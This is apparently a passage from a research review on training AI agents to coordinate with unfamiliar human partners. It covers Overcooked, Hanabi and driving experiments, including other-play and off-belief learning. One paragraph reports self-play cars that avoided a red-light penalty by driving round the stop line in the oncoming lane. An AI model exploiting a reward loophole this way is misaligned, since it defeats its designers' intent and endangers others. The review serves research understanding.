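Kang and colleagues produce varied partners by making some situations costly. They choose a state $\tilde s$ that has come up in training, and take points from a partner for reaching it:

$$\tilde r(s,x,y,s')=r(s,x,y)-\alpha\,\mathbf{1}[s'=\tilde s],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the next state is $\tilde s$ and 0 otherwise. (In practice the penalty grows as the state gets closer to $\tilde s$.) A partner that loses points for using its usual corridor has to find the next best way to make soup, so each blocked state gives rise to a different way of working. Two kinds of training run side by side:

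- The partner plays the altered game with its own copy, and its network takes the blocked state as an input.
- The agent plays the original game, half the time with its own copy and half the time with one of these partners. It gets no information about which state the partner is avoiding.

The partners aren't frozen, but they learn only from playing with their own copies, so they never learn to make room for the agent.

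Blocking the state in which a cook picks up a dish would make it impossible to serve soup. The program therefore estimates $\Delta V$, the amount each block lowers the score, and chooses which states to block with probability proportional to $\exp(-\beta\Delta V)$. It raises $\beta$ from 0 to 1 during training, so nearly any state may be blocked at first, and harmful blocks become rare later.

These scores come from Kang and colleagues' simulations. The first number in each cell is the score with a partner from the same training run, and the second is the score with partners from separate runs of the same method.

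| Training method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 158 / 32 | 287 / 41 | 253 / 187 | 200 / 10 |
| Fictitious co-play | 103 / 107 | 159 / 166 | 224 / 227 | 128 / 140 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 87 / 83 | 142 / 143 | 203 / 205 | 38 / 43 |
| State blocking | 246 / 168 | 333 / 316 | 257 / 256 | 193 / 160 |

The self-play row shows how much agents can lose from mismatched conventions alone. In Coordination Ring, two expert cooks from different training runs score about six-sevenths less than two from the same run. Fictitious co-play removes that loss but lowers the score with a familiar partner. State blocking keeps scores high with both familiar and unfamiliar partners.

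Conventions matter even more in a second task, where four agents start in the middle of a small grid and earn the most when each stands on a different one of four goals. All 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals are equally good. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own team and 77 with strangers. Fictitious co-play scored only 236 with strangers, while state blocking scored 957. Fictitious co-play's low score is unsurprising because ten self-play runs that each settle on one assignment can cover at most ten of the 24.

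Training with an expert partner still helps. In Counter Circuit, removing the agent's own copy from training lowered the agent's score with strangers from 168 to 69, and removing the blocked partners lowered it to 38. The agent seems to need practice both at the best joint plan and with partners who don't follow it.

Kang and colleagues also tested seven methods with 40 people, each of whom played 35 one-minute rounds without knowing which method had produced their partner. The state-blocking agent scored highest in all five kitchens and had the fewest collisions per soup, and participants rated their coordination with it highest.

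Kang and colleagues' method convincingly beats self-play, but its lead over other methods is less certain. They tuned their own method's settings separately for each kitchen. Their version of fictitious co-play saved partners at one third, two thirds and the end of training, so its pool had no untrained networks and covered only part of the range of skill in Strouse and colleagues' pool. Strouse and colleagues had found that removing the earlier versions of partners hurt performance the most.

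### Inferring the partner's strategy during play

An agent trained with a varied pool has to work out for itself how to respond to each partner. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, make this step explicit. They record games between simulated partners, fit a generative model of playing styles much like the one in GAMMA, and group the styles into a few types. They then train an agent with partners of each type, giving it the partner's type as it plays.

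With a new partner, nobody can tell the agent the type, so it keeps a weight $w_c$ for each type $c$. The model predicts what a partner of each type would do next. When the partner does $y$, to which type $c$ had given probability $p_c(y)$, the program updates the weights in two steps:

$$\tilde w_c\ \propto\ w_c\,p_c(y)^{\eta},\qquad w_c^{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c+\frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of types, $\eta$ sets how strongly each observation counts, and $\alpha$ is a small number. With $\eta=1$, the first step is Bayes' rule. The second step gives a small share of the weight back to every type, in case the partner starts to behave like a different type. The agent then acts as it learned to with the type that has the highest weight.

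An example with invented numbers shows why that is useful. Suppose the types are "clockwise" and "anticlockwise", and each moves in its own direction with probability 0.8 and in the other with probability 0.2. After 20 clockwise moves, Bayes' rule alone favours "clockwise" by $4^{20}$ to 1, about a trillion to one. If the person then turns round, the agent needs 20 anticlockwise moves to get back to even odds. With $\alpha=0.1$, the weight of "anticlockwise" never falls below 0.05, and it becomes the more probable type after two anticlockwise moves. When Li and colleagues swapped the simulated partner halfway through a round, a version of their agent without the second step did not detect the change and earned less from then on.

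Li and colleagues tested the agent with people in a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes, three cooking stations and a time limit on orders. Each of the 119 participants played three four-minute rounds in one kitchen, with a different agent each time. The new agent scored higher than both an agent trained by GAMMA and an agent trained directly with the simulated population ($p<.05$ for each). None of the three agents had been trained on human play. The researchers excluded inactive players, and their statistics for the team scores suggest that about 86 people remained in that comparison.

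The GAMMA agent is the more informative comparison because it also trained with partners from a generative model of the same population. Varied practice alone is therefore unlikely to explain the new agent's lead. The new agent was told its partner's type in training and inferred it in play, which probably helped, but the two agents also sampled their training partners differently.

The method was weaker with simulated partners in a kitchen like Forced Coordination, where the agent trained directly with the population did best, scoring 79 against 57 in one comparison. Neither cook can finish a soup alone there, so an agent that practises with many poor partners earns very little and learns slowly. The inference also works only for people who play somewhat like one of the known types.

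### Do half-trained agents resemble beginners?

Fictitious co-play uses its half-trained agents as stand-ins for less skilled people. Biswas, Guan and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents*, compared such agents with less skilled people in Overcooked and concluded that they behave very differently, because self-play agents don't learn the way people do. For example, a half-trained network might carry onions perfectly without having learned what to do with a dish, whereas a person playing for the first time knows that soup has to reach the serving area and is mainly slow and unsure of the controls.

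The criticism is plausible, but the agent that had trained with early versions still did much better with 114 real partners than the agent that had trained only with experts. A weak partner can be useful without being lifelike, since any partner that often fails to do its part will teach the agent not to count on it.

The behavior the agent learns instead may still be wrong for a human beginner, because the best policy with an untrained partner is usually to ignore it and cook alone. A slow but sensible person would be better served by an agent that takes the onions she hands over, as one participant in Strouse and colleagues' study requested. Team scores can hide this problem in kitchens where one good cook can manage without help. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) argues more generally that reward alone can be a misleading measure of cooperation, and proposes measuring how much each player's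 actions depend on the other's.

More lifelike partners may therefore help. Bansal et al. (2024), in *Cognitive Bias for Human-AI Ad Hoc Teamwork*, built known human biases into a pool of partners without using recordings of human play, and report better results in Overcooked than with pools that lacked these biases. Pools that include saved early versions of agents are still common. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, trained their agent with such a pool and found that it scored higher than an earlier design in a test with 19 people. Both agents had trained with the same kind of pool, so the comparison doesn't show whether the pool's members resemble people.

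Frozen partners also differ from people in that they don't adapt to the agent. For this reason, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) train agents with adaptive partners in *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*.

Even so, when Strouse, Sarkar and Kang and their colleagues each compared varied training directly with self-play, varied training worked better with real people every time. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), who vary the kitchen instead of the partner in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, also say that population methods generally work better with people than self-play does. The partners in these pools were often nothing like a human cook. An agent can become a better partner for people without human data if it doesn't train only with a partner that always does its half of the same plan.

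## Wrong expectations or unfamiliar situations?

Training with varied partners teaches an agent not to count on one fixed plan, and it also gives the agent practice in many situations that two identical experts would never get into. Self-play agents may fail with people because they lack this practice, so a new partner leads them into situations they have never trained on, whatever they expect her to do. Carroll and colleagues raised this possibility in 2019 and thought it unlikely, but later experiments suggest that it explains a good part of the problem.

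A neural network returns an action in every state, but training corrects its actions only in the states that come up. In other states, the agent's behaviour depends on how the network happens to generalise and may be sensible or useless.

In principle, you could tell the two explanations apart by replacing the person with a copy of the agent in the middle of a round. Suppose agent $a$ and person $h$ reach state $s$ and then stop making soup, and the copy takes over from $h$ there. Let $J_s(a,b)$ be the average reward still to come when $a$ and $b$ play on from $s$.

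- If $J_s(a,a)$ is low, although two competent cooks could easily carry on from $s$, the agent doesn't know how to play from there.
- If $J_s(a,a)$ is high, the agent can play from $s$ with a partner like itself. If $J_s(BR(h),h)$ is also well above $J_s(a,h)$, the agent is losing points because it plays as if the person were its copy.

### Unit tests for cooks

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed a method from software engineering. A unit test checks that a program gives the right output for one awkward input. Their version puts an agent into a hand-made kitchen situation where the right move is obvious to a person, and counts how often the agent makes it. They wrote three kinds of test:

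- In a state test, the situation is odd but the right move hardly depends on the partner. For example, a finished soup is standing on a counter, and the agent should deliver it.
- In a partner test, the right move depends on what the partner is doing. If both cooks hold an onion and the partner is closer to the pot, the agent should put its own onion down.
- In a memory test, the partner stands still or moves at random, and the agent should notice this over time and take over her work.

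None of the trained agents scored above 65%. A wrong expectation about the partner can't easily explain a failed state test, because the right move is nearly the same with any partner. To check the tests, Knott and colleagues also ran a planning program that works out its next task from whatever situation it is in. It passed 86% of the state tests and 95% of the partner tests.

These agents had trained with human models, either clones or planning programs with human-like faults, rather than by pure self-play. So practice with a more human partner had not prepared them for unusual situations. The clones themselves did even worse, passing only 21% of the state tests.

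Knott and colleagues then started the agents' training rounds from situations in recorded games between two people. The agents passed more tests of almost every kind. But their average score with 20 simulated partners stayed level if they had trained with clones, and fell if they had trained with planning programs. Knowing what to do in rare situations evidently didn't help much with a typical partner. This is only weak evidence against the coverage explanation of self-play's failures, because an agent that trains with a human model already visits many of the situations a typical partner brings about, so it has much less to gain from starting in recorded situations than a self-play agent does.

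Early trials with people didn't answer the question either, because human behaviour varied so much that Knott and colleagues would have needed a huge sample to compare the agents.

Gessler and colleagues saw similar failures when they tried the 2019 agents in an online demonstration. If a person left plates on several counters in the Cramped Room kitchen, the agents made no progress, even though everything they needed was within reach. They stood in corners or kept picking up the same onion and putting it down again. The agent trained with a human clone also struggled.

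### A game without a coordination problem

Gessler and colleagues built a small game in which unfamiliar situations are the only possible cause of failure. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of $N$ buttons, numbered from 0. Button $k$ lights bulb $2k$ for a cat and bulb $2k+1$ for a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal. Both players get 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong.

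An even bulb means a cat and an odd bulb means a dog whichever button Alice prefers, so Bob can always guess correctly without a convention. Yet when Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play, the partners in each pair did well together but failed with members of other pairs. Each Alice had settled on particular buttons, so her Bob had never learned what the other bulbs meant. A Bob who trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random scored perfectly with everyone.

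The lever game is the opposite case. It has only one situation, which every player has faced many times, so two strangers can fail only by choosing different levers. Overcooked-AI could resemble either game.

### Starting from other agents' situations

To find out, Gessler and colleagues changed where self-play begins but kept the agent's own copy as its only training partner:

1. Ten agents play with one another without learning, and the program saves every tenth state.
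2. Each agent then trains with its copy, starting every round from a randomly chosen saved state.
3. The program repeats both steps ten times during training, so that the saved states keep up with the agents.

The total amount of training is the same as in ordinary self-play. These are the average scores with the agent's own copy and with the nine other agents:

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own copy | Ordinary self-play: others | Saved states: own copy | Saved states: others |
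|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the loss in Overcooked comes from poor coverage of states rather than any deeper coordination problem. The Forced Coordination kitchen strongly supports this, because the gap almost disappears there. But in Coordination Ring, where you would most expect conventions to clash, the gap only shrinks from 118 points to 71, so about 60% of it remains.

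Part of that remaining gap may come from differences in skill. Some agents trained with saved states learned a much faster method and scored about 300 with their copies, while half stayed near the old level of 200 to 220. A fast agent can lose points with a slower partner even if they agree on the plan.

The failures also became milder. In ordinary self-play, some pairs of strangers delivered hardly any soup. After training from saved states, no pair failed completely in any of the three kitchens where pairs had done so before. Lack of practice therefore seems to explain the total breakdowns better than it explains the smaller, steady losses.

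The method may have changed more than coverage. If a round starts with both cooks halfway round the ring and heading anticlockwise, the agent practises carrying on in that direction. It may learn to follow whatever direction the situation suggests, which weakens its old convention. The saved states also came from the same ten agents that later served as test partners, so a partner from outside that group would have been a harder test.

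A more serious limit is that every test partner was another AI agent. Self-play agents are quick and skilled, so pairing two of them hardly tests the assumption that a partner is competent. The results show why experts from separate training runs fail with one another, but not why such an expert fails with a person who is slow or hasn't noticed that onions can be passed across the counter.

### Hidden recipes

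Practice in more situations helps much less when the cooks need to share information. In OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues' new version of the game, each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen. The recipe varies, and a cook has to stand near an indicator to see it. The team can lose 20 points for a wrong soup, so scores can fall below zero.

Three types of kitchen give the cook who can't see the recipe different clues. Each cell shows the score with the agent's own copy and then with strangers:

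| Kitchen | Available clue | Ordinary self-play | Saved states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | A button that reveals the recipe at a cost | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 |
| Test Time Simple | Whether a delivery was correct | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 |
| Demo Cook Simple | The ingredients the informed cook puts in the pot | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 |

Self-play agents invent their own signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. A partner from another training run doesn't know what they mean, and the pair may stall or keep delivering the wrong soup. Training from saved states can get an agent used to seeing an ingredient on the counter, but the agent can't learn from this what a particular stranger means by putting it there. In Grounded Coordination Simple, more than 170 points of the gap remain after this training.

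The method worked better in Demo Cook Simple. An ingredient in the pot is a clue to the recipe whoever put it there, much as an odd bulb always means a dog. Practice in unfamiliar situations may be enough when the right reaction is the same with every partner. (In a larger version of this kitchen, though, the score with strangers rose only from 40 to 60.)

Fictitious co-play didn't solve these kitchens either. In Grounded Coordination Simple it scored 46 with strangers, the highest score of the four methods tested there, but only 64 with a copy of itself. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small pool of partners and think a larger one might have helped.

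### One partner in many kitchens

Jha and colleagues tested the coverage explanation with people. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, they keep the agent's copy as its only partner and change the kitchen in every round. The target is

$$\arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}_m\bigl[J_m(a,a)\bigr],$$

where $m$ is a randomly generated kitchen and $J_m$ is the score there. The generator takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, scatters the pots, dispensers, serving areas and cooks, and sometimes turns the whole map on its side. It can produce about $10^{17}$ kitchens, and Jha and colleagues excluded the five standard arrangements from training. An agent in these conditions can't succeed by memorising a route.

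They then recruited 80 people, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring. Each person played short rounds with a series of agents in random order. The many-kitchen agent had never trained in either kitchen, yet it scored higher than a self-play agent and a fictitious co-play agent that had trained in the very kitchen where they were tested. (The lead over fictitious co-play was significant at $p<.001$.)

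The many-kitchen agent scored lower than an agent called E3T. E3T had also trained in the test kitchen, with a partner that acted partly at random, and had learned to predict its partner's moves. But people rated the many-kitchen agent above E3T, and it collided with them less often than any other agent did. Jha and colleagues suggest that its readiness to adapt can lower the score when the person follows a poor plan.

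So an agent can become a better partner for people even if it trains only with a copy of itself. This is the best evidence that self-play fails with people partly because the agent practises in a narrow range of situations, and not just because of its training partner.

But training in many kitchens also changes an agent's habits. Jha and colleagues recorded where agents walked in Counter Circuit. One ordinary self-play agent went clockwise and another anticlockwise, and they struggled when paired. The many-kitchen agent had no fixed route and spent most of its time near the pots, the dispensers and the serving area. An agent without a fixed route is better prepared for unusual situations and relies less on its partner to go a particular way, so both explanations predict that people will find it easier to work with.

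The agent also needed a memory to learn properly, both in the cooking game and in a simpler task. This suggests that it was responding to its partner's recent moves as well as to the current state.

### Conventions that survive a change of kitchen

Jha and colleagues added E3T's partly random partner to their own method to test whether an agent would do even better by training with many partners in many kitchens. In simulation, the score with unfamiliar partners in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28, perhaps because the combined task was too hard for the network to learn in the time available.

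Zhang and colleagues made the combination work by running fictitious co-play across generated kitchens. They used these kitchens to train both the pool of self-play agents and the new agent that learns to play with them. The new agent also had to predict the kitchen's next state, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's move.

One comparison of the methods used a small foraging game with two goals, where two agents score only if they stand on the same goal. The goals move from round to round. An agent trained by self-play across many goal positions did well with new positions, but its score dropped with a new partner. When both the positions and the partner were new, it scored about half as much as the agent that had also trained with varied partners.

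Changing the environment therefore doesn't always prevent conventions. A rule such as "go to the goal further left" or "go to the upper goal" would work wherever the goals are. Two agents that had learned different rules would each have a rule for every situation and still end up on different goals.

The same thing happened in the cooking game. Zhang and colleagues took agents they had trained in many kitchens and placed them in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, each holding an onion. Some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. None had trained in Coordination Ring, so they must have carried these preferences over from other kitchens.

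In the test with 73 people, the new agent scored significantly higher than all five agents it was compared with, including the many-kitchen self-play agent. Varied partners probably contributed, but the new agent also had the prediction task, and removing that task lowered its scores with other AI agents. The test didn't include an agent trained by self-play in a single kitchen, so we can't tell from it how much the method reduces the usual failure.

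In Coordination Ring, Zhang and colleagues found a state in which the upper pot held two onions, the right-hand pot held one, and the agent was holding an onion. With a skilled simulated partner, the agent tended to use the nearer, right-hand pot, which would then need one more onion. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to walk to the upper pot and complete that soup itself. The agent had met this state many times, and the two cases differed in how much it could rely on its partner.

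### Self-play on the road

Researchers have also used self-play to train driving programs, with copies of one policy controlling all the cars in a simulation. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using such programs on real roads. Drivers all gain from avoiding crashes and following the same conventions, although driving isn't a common-payoff game, because each driver has her own destination.

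Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, rewarded their cars for reaching the destination and penalized them for colliding or leaving the road. After the program had driven for the equivalent of about 60 years, they tested it in 10,000 recorded scenes of real traffic. In each scene, the program drove one car and every other road user repeated its recorded movements.

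The self-play program caused a collision in 2.1% of these scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues then trained another version with a penalty for driving differently from a clone of human drivers. This version caused a collision in only 0.7% of scenes, even though the clone had learned from just 30 minutes of recordings. In one illustrated scene, the pure self-play car squeezes through a narrow gap, while the other version waits for the traffic to pass.

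These figures measure how well a program drives among cars that replay recorded human driving. Those cars never react to the program, so the figures don't measure how well it would drive among live drivers. If the program pulls out and relies on another car to slow down, the recorded car keeps going and they crash, though a live driver might have avoided the crash by braking. The test can therefore exaggerate the danger of relying on others. It also misses any problems that arise when a person responds to the program in an unexpected way.

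Nor does the improvement favour either explanation. The penalty made the program drive more like a person, and since its copies drove the other cars in training, it made those more human as well. The program then had better expectations and more realistic practice. It was also simply safer, since collisions among its own copies fell from 1.0% to 0.2%. (The share of scenes in which the car left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%.)

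Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, describe two failures that match the two explanations more closely. They trained cars on a map of Tartu in Estonia and tested them on other maps, among cars controlled by a simple program. On 17% of the routes their car got stuck, for one of two reasons:

- It pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. Both braked in time, and then neither made room for the other.
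- It stopped in the middle of a tight bend although there was space to go on. Sisask and colleagues think that such bends were too unlike the roads in its training.

The bend is a clear case of an unfamiliar situation, if they are right. The standoff looks more like two agents each waiting for the other to move, though the car may also have had little practice at getting out of standoffs. Other failures fit neither explanation. Some cars avoided a red light by driving round the stop line in the oncoming lane, because the training penalty applied only to crossing the line itself.

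### How to separate the explanations with people

A wrong expectation and an unfamiliar situation often occur one after the other. Suppose a self-play agent sets off clockwise round the ring, expecting its human partner to do the same, but she comes the other way. They meet head on, which never happened when the agent trained with a copy of itself, and it keeps trying to walk forward. The wrong expectation wastes a few steps, but the agent may then stay stuck for the rest of the round because it has never practised getting out of this situation. This would explain why training from saved states removed the complete failures in Coordination Ring but still left a large gap.

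Some failures fit only one explanation. Plates left on the counters confuse an agent even though the right move doesn't depend on its partner, so the cause is lack of practice. The 2019 coupled planner failed because its expectations were wrong, since no state was unfamiliar to it. Wrong expectations are also needed to explain the failures involving private signals in the hidden-recipe kitchens and clashing rules in the foraging game.

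To find out how much each contributes with people, an experimenter could train three agents with the same network for the same length of time:

1. an ordinary self-play agent;
2. an agent that trains with its own copy, but starts its rounds from situations recorded while other people played with self-play agents;
3. an agent that starts from those same situations, but trains with varied or human-like partners.

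New participants would then play with all three. If most of the improvement came between the first agent and the second, lack of practice would be the main cause. If it came between the second and the third, the training partner's behaviour would matter more. The training rounds should be short, because a different partner soon leads the agent into different situations, which would again mix the two causes.

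An easier check needs only recordings of people playing with self-play agents. At each point where a team stops delivering soup, the experimenter could put two copies of the agent into the same state and let them play on. If the copies also get stuck, the agent can't handle the situation. If they keep cooking, the problem is how the agent works with that person.

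## Evidence from Hanabi, where partners must read each other's signals

Agents in the hidden-recipe kitchens often failed with strangers because they couldn't tell what a stranger's signal meant. The card game Hanabi depends almost entirely on such signals. The players, usually two in this research, work together to build five stacks of cards, one in each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player sees her partner's cards but not her own. On her turn she plays a card, discards one or gives a hint, which names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in her partner's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens, uses one for each hint, and gets one back mainly by discarding a card. Each card that fits on a stack scores a point, up to 25. If a card doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and under the usual rules a team that loses all three scores zero.

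Because hints are scarce, experienced pairs use each one to convey more than its literal content. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a pair who name a card's colour only if the card can go on a stack straight away, so "green" also means "playable".

Self-play agents develop much stranger codes. Hu and colleagues' 2020 paper on other-play describes an agent that names the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card in the partner's hand. An agent from a separate training run takes the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. A person would guess neither meaning, because people expect a hint to be about the cards it points to.

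These agents averaged 24.0 points with their own copies and 2.5 in cross-play. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, had reported a similar result for separately trained learning agents, which scored only slightly above zero together. Lack of practice can't easily explain the first misreading, because both agents have seen hints about the fifth colour many times in training. They have learned different meanings for those hints.

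### Other-play

Other-play changes the self-play objective so that an agent gains nothing from an arbitrary code. Its target is

$$\arg\max_{(a,b)}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\bigl[J(a,\phi(b))\bigr],$$

where $\phi$ is a randomly chosen relabeling that leaves the game unchanged. The agent still trains with a copy of itself, but the copy sees the game with different labels.

The lever game shows the effect if one of the ten levers pays 0.9 and the other nine still pay 1. Self-play settles on one of the nine. Under other-play, the relabeled copy is equally likely to pull any of those nine, so choosing one of them earns only 1/9 on average. Other-play therefore chooses the 0.9 lever, which both players can find because relabeling never changes which lever it is.

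In Hanabi, the program shuffles the colours separately for each player in every training game. If a hint about the fifth colour means "discard your first card" to one player, the other sees it as a hint about a different colour, so the code fails. The program can't shuffle the numbers, because the stacks have to be built in numerical order.

Other-play doesn't remove every private code. Agents trained with it in the 2021 experiments consistently used number hints to tell a partner to play a card. One agent in the 2020 paper used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that works however the program shuffles the colours. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends the method to learned equivalences that go beyond relabelling.

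Other-play raised the average cross-play score from 2.5 to 15.3. Without other-play, an extra training task in which the agent had to predict whether its own cards were playable raised the score to 17.7. With both changes, the score was 22.1.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. To reduce the effect of luck, two people played each deck, one with each agent.

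The teams averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. In this test, teams kept their points even if they lost all their lives, which happened in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, worse on three and equally well on two ($p=.004$).

The self-play agent in this test had averaged about 21 points with agents that differed from it only in the random seed used in training. Its high cross-play score was therefore a poor guide to how well it played with people.

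### A partner that people disliked

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues compared the other-play agent with SmartBot, a program that follows handwritten rules. They expected people to score higher with the other-play agent and to prefer it, because its designers had trained it to work with unfamiliar partners.

The study had 29 participants. Each played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. About half started with each agent. Participants rated their partner after every game and compared the two agents at the end.

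The type of agent had no detectable effect on the score ($p=.71$), but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question, including which agent they trusted and understood more. MIT's account of the study, *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, reports that people found the learned agent unpredictable and unreliable and felt negatively about it even when the team scored well.

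With only 29 people, the study could have missed a modest difference in score, and it compared just one agent of each kind. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) describes SmartBot as using common human conventions, so people may have preferred it because its hints meant what they expected, whether or not a programmer wrote its rules by hand. Still, the result shows that there can be a serious problem with a partner that isn't visible in the score.

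### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning removes arbitrary meanings more thoroughly. The agent interprets all earlier moves as if a random player had made them. Such a player might point out a green card whether or not it is playable, so the agent learns from the hint only that the card is green.

If the agent treated its partner's future moves as random too, it would have no reason to give useful hints. It therefore assumes that both players will follow its own policy from now on. In its simplest form, the agent's policy $a$ chooses the action

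$$\arg\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim B_0(o)}\bigl[Q_a(s,x)\bigr].$$

Here $o$ is everything the player has observed, and $B_0(o)$ gives the probabilities of the possible hidden cards, calculated as if earlier moves were random. $Q_a(s,x)$ is the average reward from doing $x$ in state $s$ when both players follow $a$ afterwards. The agent still relies on its partner being competent, but no longer on her past moves having a private meaning.

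Hu and colleagues illustrate this with another game, in which Bob has to guess whether Alice has seen a cat or a dog. A correct guess again earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal. She can also end the game and earn 1 point.

- Self-play agents use the light. They earn 10 with their own copy, but with agents from other runs they earn 10 or lose 10, depending on whether both chose the same code.
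- An agent that expects its partner to act randomly in the future ends the game for 1 point, since a random Bob would waste any information.
- Off-belief agents remove the barrier and earn 5 with one another every time.

Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given assumption about past moves, the method has only one solution. Separate training runs should therefore produce compatible agents. (The proof requires players to take turns. In a game with simultaneous moves, such as Overcooked-AI, a designer would first have to put the moves in an artificial order, and the choice of order can change the result.)

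The procedure can also build meanings step by step. A level-1 agent reads past moves as random. A level-2 agent reads them as the moves of a level-1 agent, so it can infer that a partner who gives a hint probably meant to share something useful. Each further level uses the one below in the same way. These are the average scores in two-player Hanabi:

| Training method | Own copy | Separate runs | Human clone |
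|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Other-play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 8.6 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 13.6 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 16.8 |

(The self-play agents had different network designs, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the rest.)

The level-1 agents scored nearly 21 points using little more than the literal content of hints. They scored lower than the other-play agents when paired with their own copy but higher when paired with the clone, which suggests that the other-play agents' remaining codes hurt their play with the clone. Further levels of reasoning raised the score with the clone, mostly at level 2. Hu and colleagues did not test these agents with people.

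### Staying close to human play

Designers with many recorded human games can train an agent on what people mean by their hints. But an agent trained as a best response to a clone, a model that imitates the people in those games, may learn odd signals that make the clone play well and would confuse a person.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, therefore penalize moves that people rarely make. Their agent chooses

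$$\arg\max_x\ \bigl[Q(o,x)+\lambda\ln\hat h(x\mid o)\bigr],$$

where $Q(o,x)$ is the expected score from move $x$ and $\hat h(x\mid o)$ is the probability that the human clone gives to it. The logarithm is never above zero, so the second term is a penalty, and it grows as the move becomes less human. At $\lambda=0$ the agent considers only the score. As $\lambda$ grows, it comes closer to imitating the clone.

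If people make one move half the time and another 1% of the time, the penalties differ by $0.1\ln 50\approx0.39$ at $\lambda=0.1$, the value used in training. The agent therefore makes the rare move only if it expects that move to earn at least about 0.4 points more than the common one.

The full method has three steps:

1. Train a clone on about 235,000 human games. Then use search with several values of $\lambda$ to generate games by stronger but still human-like players, and train a new partner model on those games.
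2. Train an agent as a best response to this partner model, with the penalty for unusual moves.
3. Before each move in a real game, simulate what would follow each legal move and correct serious mistakes, while otherwise keeping close to the trained agent.

In the first test, 56 people of varied skill each played one game with the new agent, one with an ordinary best response to a clone, and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. The researchers disguised the players' identities and made the agents pause before moving.

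| People tested | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With the new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The two agents did about equally well. Both averaged higher than the human experts, though with standard errors of about 1.3 to 1.5 points, the difference could be due to chance. The experts did very well with one another but badly with beginners. Beginners make more mistakes, but that can't fully explain the low score if the agents really did better with the same people. The experts may have relied on conventions that the beginners didn't know. Hu and colleagues note that expert players have settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, and that many experts mostly play with people they know.

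In a second test, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.2 points with the new agent and 21.2 with the ordinary best response ($p=.097$). They got a perfect score in 32% of games with the new agent and 23% with the best response ($p=.058$). This is suggestive evidence that the new method helps with experts. The study didn't test the method's three steps separately, so we can't tell how much the penalty contributed.

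### A common test

Earlier researchers tested their Hanabi agents with different people and different private clones (models trained to imitate human players), which made the results hard to compare. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) provide common test partners. They trained clones on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, then improved them by self-play with a penalty for departing from the original clone.

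This second stage repaired the clones' worst failures. The original clones scored zero in 11% to 18% of two-player games with their own copies, while the resulting proxies did so in at most 0.1%. The proxies still predicted people's moves with 63% accuracy, 3 percentage points below one clone and 8 below the other. They also gave hints about as often as people did. But Dizdarević and colleagues haven't tested the proxies in games with people, which they call the ultimate validation.

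Entrants can train with only 3,079 human games, 1,858 of them for two players. They don't get the proxies themselves, but connect their finished agent to them over the internet for 1,000 games. The first results were:

| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.0 | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.0 | 11.6 |
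| Other-play | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Clone improved by penalized self-play | 12.8 | 14.0 |
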